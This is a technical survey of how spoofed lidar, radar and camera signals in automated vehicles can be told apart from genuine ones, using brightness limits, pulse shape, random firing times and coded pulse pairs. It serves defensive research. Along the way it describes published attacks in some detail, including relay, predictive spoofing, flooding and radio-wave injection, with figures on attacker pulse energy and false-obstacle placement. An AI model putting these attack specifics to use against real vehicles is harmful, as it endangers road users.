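# Telling spoofed lidar, radar and camera signals from genuine ones by their measurable features

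## What a sensor receives, and how a false signal differs from a true one

Automated cars and mobile robots sense their surroundings mainly with lidar, radar and cameras. A lidar measures distance with laser light, usually by timing short pulses. A radar measures distance and speed with radio waves. A camera records the light that a scene reflects or gives off. All three respond to any energy of the right kind that reaches them, so a person with a suitable transmitter can add their own signal. Spoofing means doing this to make the sensor report something untrue, such as a car on an empty road or an empty road where a pedestrian is standing.

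Spoofed signals are rarely perfect copies of genuine ones. They may be too strong, arrive at the wrong time or come from the wrong direction, and engineers have built tests for each of these differences. How well a test can work depends on what the sensor measures and how much of that measurement is still available when the test runs.

### How a lidar turns light into points

A pulsed lidar fires a laser pulse lasting a few nanoseconds (billionths of a second) in a known direction. Some of that light reflects off an object and returns as an echo. The delay between the pulse and its echo is the time of flight, t. Since the light travels out and back, the distance to the object is d = ct/2, where c is the speed of light, about 30 cm per nanosecond. An echo from a wall 30 m away arrives after 200 ns, and a timing error of 1 ns changes the measured distance by 15 cm.

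After each shot, the receiver accepts light only until an echo from its maximum range would have arrived, which takes about 1,330 ns for a range of 200 m. A conventional lidar cannot tell an echo from any other light that arrives in this window (Nonaka, Matsuno and colleagues, 2026, *A Secure dToF LiDAR SoC with Dual-Domain Fingerprinting and Event-Driven AFE Circuit*), and nearly all attacks on lidar rely on this.

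A single lidar pulse often produces more than one echo. The beam widens as it travels, so part of the pulse may hit a near wall while the rest continues to a far one. According to Velodyne's *VLP-32C User Manual*, the sensor can keep the strongest return, the last, or both, provided the two objects are at least a metre apart. Hesai's *Pandar128E3X User Manual* (2023) also lists the first return as an option. In *You Can't See Me* (2022), Cao, Bhupathiraju and colleagues compared spinning lidars from three makers and reported that the usual factory setting is the strongest return. This setting is based on the assumption that strong echoes tend to come from nearby obstacles, which matter most to a driver.

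An attacker can exploit that rule. Cao and colleagues sent strong false echoes to a Velodyne VLP-16, a 16-beam lidar common in this research. The echoes seemed to come from just in front of the lidar's casing, and the lidar kept them instead of the weaker echoes from real obstacles. Its filter, which removes anything nearer than 40 cm as unreliable, then removed the false points too, leaving no points in that direction.

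Each lidar point is derived from a much longer record called the full waveform, which is the light received over time for one shot. The experimental lidar in *Ghost-FWL* (Ikeda, Hara and colleagues, 2026) stores up to 700 time steps of about 1 ns for each of 512 × 400 directions, or up to about 143 million values per frame. A commercial lidar typically outputs a distance and an intensity (the received strength, as the sensor reports it) for each point. The full set of points is called the point cloud.

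Makers disclose little about how their lidars turn the received signal into a point cloud, but the general steps are known. The electronics amplify the signal, clip returns that are too strong and ignore peaks below a noise threshold. *End-to-End LiDAR optimization for 3D point cloud registration* (2026) includes these steps in its model of a lidar. For lidars that count single photons, *Ghosts in the Point Clouds* (2026) describes a typical chain that smooths the waveform, takes the few highest peaks, and computes the number of photons in each peak, their average arrival time and the spread of those times. The spread carries some information about the shape of the pulse, but the usual point cloud leaves it out. *PixSet* (2021), which presents a public collection of lidar waveforms, notes that only the position and height of the peaks are kept and the rest of the shape is lost.

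*Neural Reconstruction of LiDAR Point Clouds under Jamming Attacks via Full-Waveform Representation* (Yoshida, Sato and colleagues, 2026) gives storage, bandwidth and delay as reasons for discarding so much of the waveform, most of which is near-empty background anyway. But the loss can be decisive for a spoofing test. Software that receives only the point cloud cannot measure how fast a pulse rose, even if that would have exposed a false signal. The intensity value may also have been corrected. Velodyne calibrates it to express how reflective the object is, regardless of distance and laser power, on a scale where 0 to 100 covers ordinary surfaces and 101 to 255 covers retroreflectors such as road signs. A test for suspiciously strong light would have to undo that correction or work on the signal before it.

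### Radar and cameras

Most car radars measure delay using FMCW (frequency-modulated continuous wave) rather than timed pulses. The radar transmits continuously while sweeping its frequency upwards, and mixes the returning signal with the one it is sending at that moment. An echo was sent earlier in the sweep, so its frequency is lower, and the difference, called the beat frequency, is proportional to distance. If the sweep rises by S hertz per second, an object at distance d produces a beat frequency of 2dS/c, where c is the speed of light. With a sweep of 30 MHz per microsecond, a car 50 m away gives a beat frequency of 10 MHz. Motion adds a Doppler shift, a change in frequency that the radar measures from how the echo's phase changes between sweeps. To find direction, the radar compares the phase at neighbouring antennas, since a wave from the side reaches one slightly later than the other.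 For antennas half a wavelength apart, the phase difference is 180° times the sine of the angle, so a source 30° off centre produces a difference of 90°. Some lidars use the same kind of sweep with laser light. A false transmitter has to imitate the sweep closely enough to produce a plausible beat frequency, which researchers have done against car radars.

A camera only receives light, which its lens focuses onto a grid of pixels that accumulate charge during the exposure. In the common rolling-shutter design, each row of pixels starts its exposure slightly after the one above it. If the rows start 20 microseconds apart, a thousand rows take 20 milliseconds. A lamp that flickers 500 times a second goes through ten cycles in that time, leaving ten pairs of light and dark bands across the image, though the lamp would look steady to a human eye. The camera also adjusts its exposure and amplification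 to the brightness of the scene after a short delay, which an attacker can exploit.

### Spoofing, relay and flooding

The first demonstrations of attacks on a vehicle's lidar and camera date from 2015. In *Remote Attacks on Automated Vehicles Sensors*, Petit, Stottelaar and colleagues used cheap, ordinary components in a laboratory to attack an ibeo LUX 3 lidar and a MobilEye C2-270 driver-assistance camera. They placed the lidar one metre from a wall and carried out a relay attack, in which the attacker captures the sensor's own signal and sends it back with a false delay. The lidar reported echoes at 20 and 50 m, where there was nothing. The pulses evidently carried no mark that tied them to a particular emission.

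In a second experiment, each outgoing pulse triggered a counterfeit one after an adjustable delay. This produced a copy of the wall at about 50 m, and a burst of counterfeit pulses produced three copies, at 40, 50 and 70 m. The lidar's software classified the copies as large unknown objects and sometimes as cars. It tracked them poorly, giving one false wall three different object numbers within half a second.

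The researchers could not place a false object closer than 20 m with their relay, which they attributed to a 64 ns delay in their cables and circuits. Light travels almost 20 m in that time, but a lidar halves the round-trip path to calculate distance (d = ct/2), so the delay accounts for only about 10 m and the rest is unexplained. Even with perfect electronics, a relay cannot place a false point nearer than the attacker's device, because the sensor's pulse must reach the device before anything can come back. Sato, Hayakawa and colleagues (2023) add in *LiDAR Spoofing Meets the New-Gen* that a simple relay also cannot place an object at a different angle from the device.

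Attackers overcame both limits by learning the lidar's firing pattern and predicting the next shots. A false pulse can then arrive before the true echo would, or while the lidar is scanning in another direction. The lidar misplaces such a pulse because it assigns each point the direction in which it was aiming and does not measure where the light came from. Its optics admit light only from a limited range of angles, but that range can be wide. Cao and colleagues removed points across 45° from a single position. The number of false points also grew, from about 10 in the earliest predictive attacks to more than 6,000 in tests by Sato and colleagues. Newer lidars vary their timing, which makes their shots harder to predict. In *SoK*, Zhang, Luo and colleagues (2025) survey 121 papers and still rate faking an object within 5 m of a modern lidar as difficult.

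Flooding requires no such precision. The attacker sends so many pulses that real echoes are lost among them, and the points scatter at random or vanish. Later researchers showed that this also works on recent lidars. Researchers call it jamming or high-frequency removal, and some treat it separately from spoofing. Xu, Han and colleagues (2022), for example, leave jamming out of their survey, *SoK*, because it blocks data crudely and is usually easy to notice. However, noticing a flood does not recover a pedestrian's lost echo, as Nonaka and colleagues observe of detectors that work on the finished point cloud.

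The camera tests of Petit and colleagues are examples of flooding. A laser pointed into the lens hid part of the scene. In a dark room, a bank of infrared lamps suddenly switched on half a metre from the camera left the image almost blank for about five seconds, and the camera recovered 0.3 seconds after the lamps went off. In another test, the group played dashboard footage to the camera, and the display stopped showing the vehicle ahead when they turned on the laser. They ran no tests outdoors or on a moving vehicle, where they expected aiming to be a serious difficulty.

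### What separates an echo from another transmitter's signal

A genuine echo is a signal that left the sensor, struck an object and came back, whereas most false signals come directly from another transmitter. Every test in the following sections depends on some consequence of this difference.

The most obvious difference between a false signal and a true one is strength, though it is also the feature an attacker can most easily reduce. An ordinary surface scatters light in all directions. If it reflects 10% of the light and stands 50 m away, a lens 3 cm wide collects about one hundred-millionth of the pulse's energy. Light aimed directly at the lens avoids this loss, and Yoshida and colleagues describe attack pulses as typically higher and more uniform than reflections.

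Pulse shape is harder to copy, because how quickly a pulse rises and falls depends on the laser and the electronics that drive it, and a second laser will seldom match the first exactly. An echo also follows the timing of the pulse that caused it, so if the sensor varies that timing at random, a spoofer has to guess it. Frequency can differ too. An echo from a moving object has roughly twice the Doppler shift of a signal that travels only one way, and a separate transmitter will rarely run at precisely the sensor's frequency. An echo should arrive from the direction of the object, whereas a spoofer's signal comes from wherever the spoofer is. Finally, a real object hides what is behind it, moves in a physically possible way and usually shows up in more than one sensor.

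The principle has gaps. A relay can reproduce any pattern of timing that the sensor puts into its pulses, because it responds to each pulse as it arrives. Nonaka and colleagues, whose lidar chip puts a random pattern into each pair of pulses, accept that relays would need other defences. False points can also occur without an attacker. Ikeda and colleagues collected thousands of frames in which glass diverts the lidar's own light and produces "ghost" objects, which a test for foreign light would not reject. Neighbouring lidars, by contrast, produce foreign light with no ill intent. The principle applies only loosely to cameras, which have no signal of their own to recognise, so a test has to check whether the light looks like ordinary illumination of a real scene.

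### Detection rates and false alarms

Two numbers describe how well a test works. The detection rate is the share of false signals that it catches, and the false-positive rate is the share of genuine signals that it wrongly rejects. Some papers instead report the true-negative rate, which is 100% minus the false-positive rate. For instance, one of the two detectors proposed by Cao and colleagues has a true-negative rate of 82.5%, which means a false-positive rate of 17.5%. A rate per point is not comparable with a rate per frame or per object, so a reader also has to check which kind a paper reports.

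Even a small false-positive rate can be a problem when a sensor records many returns. If a lidar records a million genuine returns a second, a test that wrongly rejects 0.1% of them discards 1,000 good returns every second. The Hesai lidar delivers up to 3,456,000 points a second when it reports one return per shot, and twice as many when it reports two, so the same test could discard up to about 3,500 or 6,900 good returns a second.

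The harm from these losses depends on where they fall. At ten frames a second, losing 1,000 returns a second means losing 100 of the 100,000 in each frame, which would hardly matter if they were scattered at random. But Cao and colleagues counted only about 100 points on a traffic cone 3 m from their lidar. If the test consistently misclassified one kind of surface as an attack, 100 errors could erase the cone, which is a result an attacker might want.

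Because attacks are rare, even an accurate detector can raise mostly false alarms. A detector that gives one verdict per second might catch 99% of attacks and raise a false alarm in 0.1% of normal seconds. If one second in a million is under attack, a million seconds of driving (about 278 hours) will bring roughly one true alarm and 1,000 false ones. Braking at every alarm would itself be dangerous. Raising the detection rate to 100% would change almost nothing. The only remedies are to lower the false-alarm rate or to require more evidence before raising an alarm.

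One way to require more evidence is to wait until several points on the same object fail the test. If each point has a 0.1% error rate and errors are independent, five or more of a cone's 100 points would fail by chance about once in 14 million cases. Real errors are unlikely to be independent, though, because whatever makes one point on a wet, shiny or steeply angled surface look wrong also affects the other points on it.

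## Brightness and pulse shape of a single lidar return

The simplest tests check whether a single return is too strong for its apparent distance and whether its pulse has the shape the lidar's own laser would produce. Real surfaces vary widely, so both tests must tolerate a range of strengths and shapes, and a spoofed return within that range can pass.

### The most light a matt surface can return

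Suppose a lidar pulse of power P₀ strikes a matt surface at distance d, and the whole beam lands on it. The surface reflects a fraction ρ of the light (its reflectivity) and scatters it over the half of space in front of it, most strongly straight outwards. If an ideal matt surface faces the lidar, the share returning per unit of solid angle is ρ/π. A lens of area A at distance d covers a solid angle of A/d², so the received power is

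P = P₀ρA/(πd²).

According to the lidar range equation, the strength of an echo is proportional to the surface's reflectivity and inversely proportional to the square of its distance. Tilting the surface by an angle θ multiplies the strength by cos θ, and losses in the optics and the air reduce it further. Measurements by Nonaka and colleagues roughly agree with the equation. Indoors, their prototype lidar detected targets with 90% reflectivity up to 120 m away and targets with 10% reflectivity up to 50 m away. The equation predicts 40 m for the darker targets, because a surface nine times darker gives an equally strong echo at a third of the distance.

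The equation gives a brightness test. A matt surface can reflect at most 100% of the light, so its strongest possible echo from distance d is P₀A/(πd²). A stronger pulse with the same delay cannot have come from a matt surface at that distance. An engineer could measure the power received from a white panel at a known distance, multiply it by d², and use the result as the upper limit on power times d² for later returns.

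At the same distance, a surface that reflects 90% of the light returns 18 times as much as one that reflects 5%. Distance matters more, since the same surface returns 100 times as much light at 10 m as at 100 m. The 5% surface at 10 m is therefore about 5.6 times as bright as the 90% surface at 100 m. A false pulse as strong as the echo from a black car 10 m away would fail the test if its delay placed it at 100 m.

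An attacker who does not control the power of the spoofing pulse will often produce a return that is too bright. A white wall 10 m away returns about two millionths of the lidar pulse's energy to a lens 3 cm wide. If the attacker's beam is 10 cm wide when it reaches the lidar, 9% of its energy enters the same lens, so a pulse with about 1/44,000 of the energy of the lidar's own would be enough to imitate the wall.

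The test is more lenient for near objects than for distant ones, with a limit at 5 m that is 400 times the limit at 100 m. This is a problem because a false obstacle at 5 m can make a car brake hard.

Velodyne's calibrated intensity values are already multiplied by d², the square of the distance, so a pulse that is too strong for its distance will read above 100, in the range for retroreflectors.

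Retroreflectors are the main exception to the limit. Road signs, number plates and the strips on safety clothing contain tiny beads or prisms that send light back towards its source in a narrow cone, and they can return hundreds of times as much light as white paint. Polished metal can also exceed the limit if it faces the lidar. A system that discarded every return above the matt limit would delete road signs and road workers' reflective vests. It would be safer to mark such returns as suspect and check where they lie. On a real car, very bright returns come from small patches such as the number plate, not from the whole body.

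A lower limit would be much less useful, because many ordinary things weaken an echo. The surface may be dark, steeply tilted or smaller than the beam, or there may be fog in the way. *A Probabilistic Approach to Estimating Allowed SNR Values for Automotive LiDARs* (Meshcheryakov, Iskhakov and colleagues, 2022) cites a finding that dirt on a lidar's cover glass can shorten its range by up to 75%. By the range equation, that corresponds to a 16-fold loss of light.

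### Thresholds for the signal-to-noise ratio

That paper is mainly about a threshold for the signal-to-noise ratio, the strength of a signal relative to the background noise. The receiver uses the threshold to tell whether a measurement contains a pulse or only noise. A low threshold often lets noise register as a pulse, while a high one excludes weak echoes.

Meshcheryakov and colleagues choose the threshold by the Neyman–Pearson criterion, a standard rule in statistics. The designer fixes a tolerable false-alarm probability, then picks the decision rule that detects the most pulses without exceeding it. Under that rule, the receiver divides the probability of the measurement if a pulse is present by its probability if there is only noise, and reports a pulse when the ratio is high enough. The group prefers this criterion to a Bayesian method because it does not require knowing in advance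 how often pulses occur.

The paper models signal strength with a Rayleigh distribution, a lopsided bell curve common in radar work. The rule then reduces to comparing the sum of the squared measurements with a threshold. With a single measurement, noise of scale σ exceeds a threshold T with probability exp(−T²/2σ²), so a false-alarm probability of one in 1,000 requires T to be about 3.7σ. At this threshold, the receiver detects a pulse q times as powerful as the noise with probability 0.001^(1/(1+q)), which is 53% for q = 10, 93% for q = 100 and 99.3% for q = 1,000. The worked example uses a false-alarm probability of one in 1,000 and a signal-to-noise ratio of 30 decibels (a factor of 1,000), and requires a detection probability of at least 95%.

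These results come from a simulation under ideal conditions, without sunlight. The simulation uses a form of the lidar equation for light scattered back by air and haze, so its power values do not apply directly to walls and cars.

A more basic problem with using the threshold against spoofing is that it separates signal from noise, and an attacker's laser pulse is a signal. A strong false pulse would pass more easily than a weak genuine echo. *Spoofing Detection for LiDAR in Autonomous Vehicles* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2024) nevertheless describes the threshold as a way to authenticate signals and detect spoofing attacks.

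One could try to use the same criterion to tell a genuine echo from a false pulse. Recordings of ordinary driving would be enough to set the false-positive rate. However, finding the best rule also requires knowing how strong false pulses tend to be, and the attacker decides that, so the best threshold against one attacker may not work against another.

Hu and colleagues object to using intensity as evidence in general, because an object's material, size and roughness all affect how much light it returns, and moving objects make the signal-to-noise ratio vary widely. This is a strong argument against any test that expects a particular brightness from a particular object. It is a weaker argument against an upper limit on brightness, which already allows for every matt material, although the 18-fold spread between dark and light surfaces means a false pulse can vary widely in brightness and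 still pass. It is also weaker against comparing the ratio between two pulses sent moments apart, because the surface weakens both equally. Hu and colleagues use the Doppler shift instead.

### How bright false points have been

Researchers have published little about the measured intensity of false points. In *Adversarial Sensor Attack on LiDAR-based Perception in Autonomous Driving* (2019), Cao, Zhou and colleagues aimed a laser at a Velodyne VLP-16 indoors. They produced about 100 false points more than 10 m away, covering all 16 of the lidar's vertical angles and 8° horizontally. Only the roughly 60 points near the centre were stable. The paper describes these as high-intensity but gives no values.

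The difference arose because a lens concentrated the attacking beam on one area of the lidar, and pulses were stronger the closer they arrived to its centre. A false object made this way should therefore fade from the middle to the edges, whereas the brightness of a real car depends on where its paint, glass and number plates are.

The researchers tested whether so few points could fool Apollo, Baidu's open-source driving software. Adding them to recordings of real roads at 100 different angles or in 100 random patterns did not fool it. The researchers then used optimisation to find where to place the points. With 60 points placed this way, Apollo detected a fake obstacle 2 to 8 m ahead in about 75% of cases, and always classified it as a vehicle. In a simulation, one such obstacle made the car brake from 43 km/h to a standstill within a second.

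The optimisation behind this result moved the false points without changing their intensity. But a lidar that corrects for distance will report a quarter of the reflectivity if a pulse of fixed strength is moved from 10 m to 5 m. Apollo's detector uses intensity in two of its eight inputs, so this change might affect whether the attack works.

False points can also arise without light. Bhupathiraju and colleagues (2023), in *EMI-LiDAR*, used radio waves to induce a voltage in the receiver of a VLP-16. They set up the lidar in an area with no obstacles, so none of its pulses came back, and points appeared when they turned up the transmitter. Tests on a separate, similar light detector showed that the effect was strongest near its amplifiers. An optical filter cannot block this attack, and the attacker does not have to aim precisely, since radio waves pass through glass and walls. But the interference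 affects all 16 of the lidar's vertical angles at once, so the attacker cannot shape a false object row by row.

These points were dim. The researchers hypothesize that the induced voltage was above the lidar's noise threshold but below the voltage of a normal echo. An upper limit on brightness would not catch these points, but a lower limit might if they appeared close to the lidar. A return from 3 m that is only as strong as the echo from a surface with 5% reflectivity at 50 m implies a reflectivity of about 0.02%. However, spray or exhaust fumes close to the car could also produce faint returns.

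The dim points still disturbed object detection. In the group's own recordings of a pedestrian, the interference produced an average of 5.1 or 6.3 false objects per frame, depending on its pattern. In a larger test on public driving data, simulated interference at a gain of 70 decibels reduced the share of pedestrians that the PointRCNN detector found from 70% to 51%. The group's equipment could reach a gain of only 25 decibels.

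Shielding would weaken the interference, but a lidar needs openings for its light. Drawing on earlier work on other sensors, Bhupathiraju and colleagues discuss adding a dummy sensor that picks up the interference but not the scene. A signal in the dummy would suggest an electrical attack. They note that it would add cost and bulk, and that radio waves may affect the two circuits differently. Software that removes noise from point clouds did not help much. After a version trained on random noise cleaned up the simulated interference, PointRCNN found 36% of pedestrians, compared with 81% in undisturbed data.

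### Rise time, fall time and width

Pulse shape is a second source of evidence, because rise time, fall time and width should all differ a little between lasers. Rise time is usually the time a pulse takes to climb from 10% to 90% of its peak, and fall time is the time it takes to drop from 90% to 10%. Width is often the time it spends above half its peak.

The receiver blurs these differences. When the light jumps suddenly, the output of a simple amplifier approaches its new level exponentially, with a time constant τ, and takes about 2.2τ to get from 10% to 90%. The amplifier's bandwidth B (roughly, the highest frequency it can follow) is 1/(2πτ). Combining the two gives

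rise time ≈ 0.35/B.

An amplifier with a bandwidth of 200 MHz has an output that takes about 1.75 ns to rise, even if the light arrives all at once. If the light pulse rises gradually, the square of the measured rise time is approximately the sum of the squares of the pulse's and the amplifier's rise times. Suppose the lidar's laser has a rise time of 1.0 ns and the attacker's has 1.5 ns. After the amplifier, they measure about 2.0 and 2.3 ns, so the amplifier reduces the difference from 50% to about 14%. If the electronics take one sample per nanosecond, each edge contains only two or three samples.

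Real surfaces add further variation. When a beam strikes a tilted surface, one side of the spot is farther away than the other, so light from the far side returns later. For a beam w wide and a surface tilted by θ, the difference in distance is w tan θ, and the light travels it twice. A beam 0.15 m wide on a surface tilted by 60° covers 0.26 m of depth, which stretches the pulse by about 1.7 ns, several times the difference between the two lasers in the example above.

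The road widens the echo even more. If a lidar 2 m above the ground aims at the road 30 m ahead, a beam 0.1 m wide covers about 1.5 m of depth, which spreads the echo over an extra 10 ns. Leaves, fences and the edges of objects also produce wide echoes when the beam hits several surfaces too close together for the lidar to separate.

Reflection can lengthen a pulse in these ways but cannot shorten it, so a receiver could reject pulses that are clearly shorter than the lidar's own pulse reflected from a flat panel. An attacker's laser with a longer pulse would pass this test, because its light would look like an echo from a tilted surface. The receiver could also check the neighbouring points, which show how the surface is tilted and therefore how much stretching to expect. For example, long pulses from an apparently flat wall facing the car would be suspicious.

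Very few experiments have tested these ideas directly on lidar. No published experiment appears to report how often rise or fall times distinguish a foreign laser's pulses from genuine echoes, or how many genuine echoes such a test would reject. The case for using pulse edges is based on physics and on results from other kinds of signal.

Pulse shape is hard to check because the usual point cloud leaves it out, and even a receiver designed for security may discard the pulse's edges. Nonaka and colleagues' chip digitises just three samples around each peak, 1 ns apart, because useful laser light arrives less than 1% of the time and continuous sampling would waste power. This cuts digitising energy by 99% and still gives distances to within 1 cm. But the samples span only 2 ns, so they miss the beginning of the rise and the end of the fall.

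When a very strong pulse exceeds the range of the receiver's electronics, they clip it, cutting off its top. The receiver then can't measure the pulse's true height, and the rise time it measures is too short. For example, a pulse that climbs steadily to its peak in 2 ns has a 10–90% rise time of 1.6 ns. If the electronics clip it at a fifth of its height, it reaches that level in 0.4 ns, and its apparent rise time is only 0.32 ns. A rule that rejects pulses with sharp edges would therefore reject strong genuine echoes, such as those from road signs and nearby white cars.

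The width of a clipped pulse still gives some indication of its strength, because a stronger pulse stays above any given level for longer, but the effect is small. For a bell-shaped pulse 4 ns wide, the time above the detection threshold is about 7 ns if the peak is 10 times the threshold and about 10 ns if it is 100 times. A steeply tilted surface, such as the road far ahead, can lengthen a pulse by more than this difference. The clipping itself may be better evidence, because few things other than a retroreflector should return enough light to cause it at 100 m.

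### Where edges do identify a sender

Elsewhere in the car, edge shapes can identify a sender very reliably. The car's computers, called electronic control units, exchange messages over a pair of wires called the Controller Area Network (CAN). Messages don't identify the unit that sent them, so an attacker who takes over one unit can imitate another. In *Scission*, Kneib and Huth (2018) showed that small voltage differences can identify the real sender.

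A unit sends a 0 by raising the voltage between the two wires to about 2 volts, and a 1 by letting the voltage return to zero. The levels and edges differ between units because of small variations in components, the electrical ground and the unit's position on the cable. Scission measures the voltage 20 million times a second and sorts the measurements into rising edges, falling edges and the steady level between them. It calculates statistics such as the mean and spread for each group and uses them to estimate which unit sent the message. It learns from 200 messages per unit, recorded in a safe environment.

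The sorting matters a great deal. In an example from a later presentation of the system, Kneib, Huth and Duplys (2020) compare two units whose average voltages differ by 0.001 volts over a whole message but by 0.068 volts on the rising edges alone.

The group tested Scission on a prototype network with ten units and on a Fiat and a Porsche, each with six units of its own and two added ones. It named the right sender for 99.85% of messages on average. That would still mean a mistake about once every 666 messages, so the system raises an alarm only if it is sufficiently confident that the wrong unit is sending, for example 70%. With that rule there were no false alarms in the tests. The price was a few missed attacks, as the detection rates show:

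| Network | Correct sender | Attack messages detected | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prototype | 99.9% | 98.5% | 0% |
| Fiat | 99.6% | 100% | 0% |
| Porsche | 99.88% | 96.82% | 0% |

*EASI* (Kneib, Schell and Huth, 2020), a later system, needs only the rising edges. It reached 99.98% on the same kinds of networks, again without false alarms. It runs on a cheap processor that takes 2 million samples a second, too few to follow a single edge, so it samples ten edges of the same message at slightly different moments and combines them into one detailed edge.

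A lidar could not easily use that method. The ten edges on the wire come from the same unit over the same path, and they are nearly identical. Successive lidar pulses strike different spots, each with its own tilt and texture, so combining their edges would mix the shape of the laser pulse with the shape of the scene. The wire also has a fixed list of senders that the system can record in advance, whereas nobody can record every laser an attacker might use. The lidar's task is easier in one respect, because it has only one legitimate sender and could measure that sender's pulse as it leaves.

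The signal characteristics used to identify a sender can change over time, even on a wire. Kneib, Schell and Huth (2019), in *On the Robustness of Signal Characteristic-Based Sender Identification*, recorded more than 80,000 messages from a Fiat 500 over four months, at temperatures from 0 to 36 °C. During a 19-week gap between recordings, the car received a new battery and radiator fan. Without updates, Scission identified 91.23% of senders correctly and detected 76.83% of attacks. With updates, the figures rose to 99.98% and 99.74%. If a change of season and a new battery can affect identification this much on a fixed pair of wires, a lidar will have to accept far more variation, because every shot hits a new surface.

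The security of the wire method depends on what the attacker controls. EASI's developers argue that someone who has taken over a unit remotely cannot reshape its edges, because its circuits and the network determine them. The attacker could only shift the voltage crudely, by draining the battery or by heating or cooling the unit. But *Two-Point Voltage Fingerprinting* (2021) warns that an attacker who controls the hardware could tamper with the transceivers, the chips that connect each unit to the wires, to imitate another unit's voltage and get past systems that measure at a single point.

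### An attacker who adjusts power and pulse shape

A lidar spoofer always controls the laser because it is the attacker's own, so Nonaka and colleagues assume the attacker can freely choose the timing and intensity of the pulses.

An attacker can pass the brightness test without much precision, because the range from 5% to 90% reflectivity leaves a margin of about a factor of four on either side of its middle. Keeping the light steady is harder, since the beam has to stay on a small, moving and often spinning target. About 40 of the 100 points in the 2019 experiments were unstable even indoors. But these errors mostly make the attacker lose points, and don't necessarily make the remaining points too bright.

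Suppose a false wall appears 40 m ahead and comes closer as the car drives on, while the false pulses reach the lidar with constant strength. If the wall's apparent reflectivity is 90% at first, it will be 5.6% at 10 m, because a real wall's echo would have become 16 times stronger. Each return is plausible on its own, so only a system that compares returns across frames would detect the change. To avoid this, the attacker would have to raise the power as the false wall gets closer.

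An attacker can also choose a laser whose pulses are at least as long as the lidar's, so that they resemble echoes from tilted surfaces. Testing brightness and pulse length together makes this slightly harder, because a surface tilted by 60° returns half as much light as one facing the lidar, and stretching the pulse lowers its peak further. A long pulse would therefore be suspicious only if it were close to the brightness limit.

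The easiest way to produce matching pulses may be to use another lidar of the same model. Hu and colleagues used two identical commercial lidars in their spoofing experiment, one as the victim. False pulses would then differ from genuine ones only because of manufacturing differences, which the variation caused by real surfaces could easily hide.

One defence that Cao and colleagues suggested in 2019 is for a lidar to randomise the waveform of its pulses and accept only echoes that match. Even a spoofer who had copied the usual pulse perfectly would then have to guess the new shape, because the lidar would choose it only as it fired. The researchers cautioned that this would require sensitive equipment and make the lidar considerably more complex.

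## Lidar pulses sent in coded pairs

The tests described so far compare arriving light with what an echo should look like. A lidar can also mark the light it sends and accept only returns that carry the mark. The crudest way, better known from radar, is to skip a transmission, so that anything that looks like an echo of it must be false. Lidar makers have instead varied the timing of their pulses, originally to keep neighbouring lidars from interfering with each other.

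### Random firing times

To make a lidar report a false car 20 m away, an attacker has to predict when the lidar will fire and make a false pulse arrive 133 ns later. If the lidar delays each shot by a random amount of up to 100 ns, its own measurements stay accurate because it starts timing when it actually fires. But the attacker's pulses appear up to 15 m from their intended distance. Each point has a different error, so the false car smears out along the line of sight.

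Sato and colleagues measured the firing intervals of five lidars that vary them. The variation caused an error in the distance of a false point, with a standard deviation of 1.5 m for the RoboSense Helios, the least random of the five, and 110 m for the Leddar Pixell, the most random. The group then simulated a false car up to 14 m ahead and ran the point clouds through five versions of PointPillars, a common object detector, each trained on different driving data. Without random timing, the detector reported the car in 88% to 100% of cases. Random timing lowered the average across the five lidars to 10% for the version used in Apollo and 16% for one trained on data from the robotaxi company Waymo. But the version trained on Lyft's data still reported the car in 90% of cases, and the one trained on nuScenes did so in 100%.

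Those two versions can recognise a car from as few as ten points. Random timing scatters the points in depth but not in direction, so such a sensitive detector may still recognise a car. The sensitivity also made the two versions harder to blind when the group simulated the removal of points. The protection from random timing therefore depends on the software as well as the lidar.

*D-SLAMSpoof* (2026), which describes an attack that makes a vehicle misjudge its own position, still lists random pulse timing as an effective defence against injected points.

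### Why flooding still works

A lidar that fires at random times still accepts any light that reaches it. The attacker can no longer control where false points appear, but doesn't need to if the goal is only to hide an object. If false pulses arrive often enough, at least one will fall in the receive window after nearly every shot. If that pulse is stronger than the real echo, a lidar that keeps only the strongest return will report the false pulse instead.

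Sato and colleagues compared both kinds of attack on lidars with different protections. The last column gives the share of points that flooding removed within the angles it reached:

| Lidar | Relevant feature | Could the attacker inject a chosen shape? | Points removed by flooding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Velodyne VLP-16 | None | Yes | 78.1% |
| Velodyne VLP-32C | Fires two beams at once | No | 72.2% |
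| Livox Horizon | Random firing times | No | 79.9% |
| Intel RealSense L515 | Random firing times | No | 91.3% |
| RoboSense Helios | Random firing times | No | 24.8% |
| Hesai XT32 | Pulse fingerprint | No | 2.1% |

The VLP-16 was the only lidar tested on which the group could draw a chosen shape. The VLP-32C prevented this largely as a side effect of firing two beams at once. Each false pulse creates two points at the same distance, and the attacker cannot place them separately.

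The low figure for the Helios is misleading because its 70° vertical field of view is much taller than the others'. In the central part, where cars and pedestrians appear, it lost about as many points as they did. In an outdoor test, flooding hid five cars from Apollo's detector for more than ten seconds.

Only the XT32 kept nearly all its points. The group also simulated a car driving at 40 km/h towards a stationary one. When flooding began 18 m or more before the obstacle, the car crashed in all ten runs with the VLP-16, the VLP-32C and the Helios, and in none with the XT32.

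The XT32's fingerprint was less useful against false objects. About 100 false points still got through by chance. When the group simulated an attacker who could get 100 random points of a car past the fingerprint, the attack's success rate fell by only 3% on average, because most detectors need few points to report a car.

### Pairs of pulses and other signatures

The XT32 sends two pulses for each distance measurement and appears to vary the gap between them at random. The receiver uses this gap as a pulse fingerprint and discards any pulses that are not separated by it. Reflection changes the gap little, because distance delays both pulses equally and a tilted surface stretches both in the same way.

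The receiver has to tolerate small errors in the gap between pulses. Hayakawa, Sato and colleagues (2024), in *WIP*, give the example of a lidar that expects a 400 ns gap and accepts gaps from 380 to 420 ns. They found that the XT32's gap varies between 250 and 450 ns. With that 40 ns window, a single false pair with a gap of 350 ns would match about one shot in five. The check would therefore reject most light from a neighbouring lidar, but an attacker could easily guess a gap that matches some shots.

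Velodyne Lidar's patent *Systems and methods for improving detection of a return signal*, filed in December 2017 and granted in April 2022, describes an earlier and broader scheme. It lists four properties that can carry a signature: the number of pulses, the spacing between them, the ratio of their amplitudes and their widths. The lidar puts a signature into each burst and checks whether the signature in the return matches it within set thresholds. If it does, the lidar uses the same pulses to calculate the distance. If it doesn't, the lidar discards the return, changes the signature for the next shot and can raise an alert. It can also change the signature after a successful match, so that an attacker can't use a recorded burst to predict the next one.

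The company's later application, also titled *Systems and methods for improving detection of a return signal* (2023), covers the same signatures but makes broader claims. Its main claim no longer requires the pulses that carry the signature to also measure distance.

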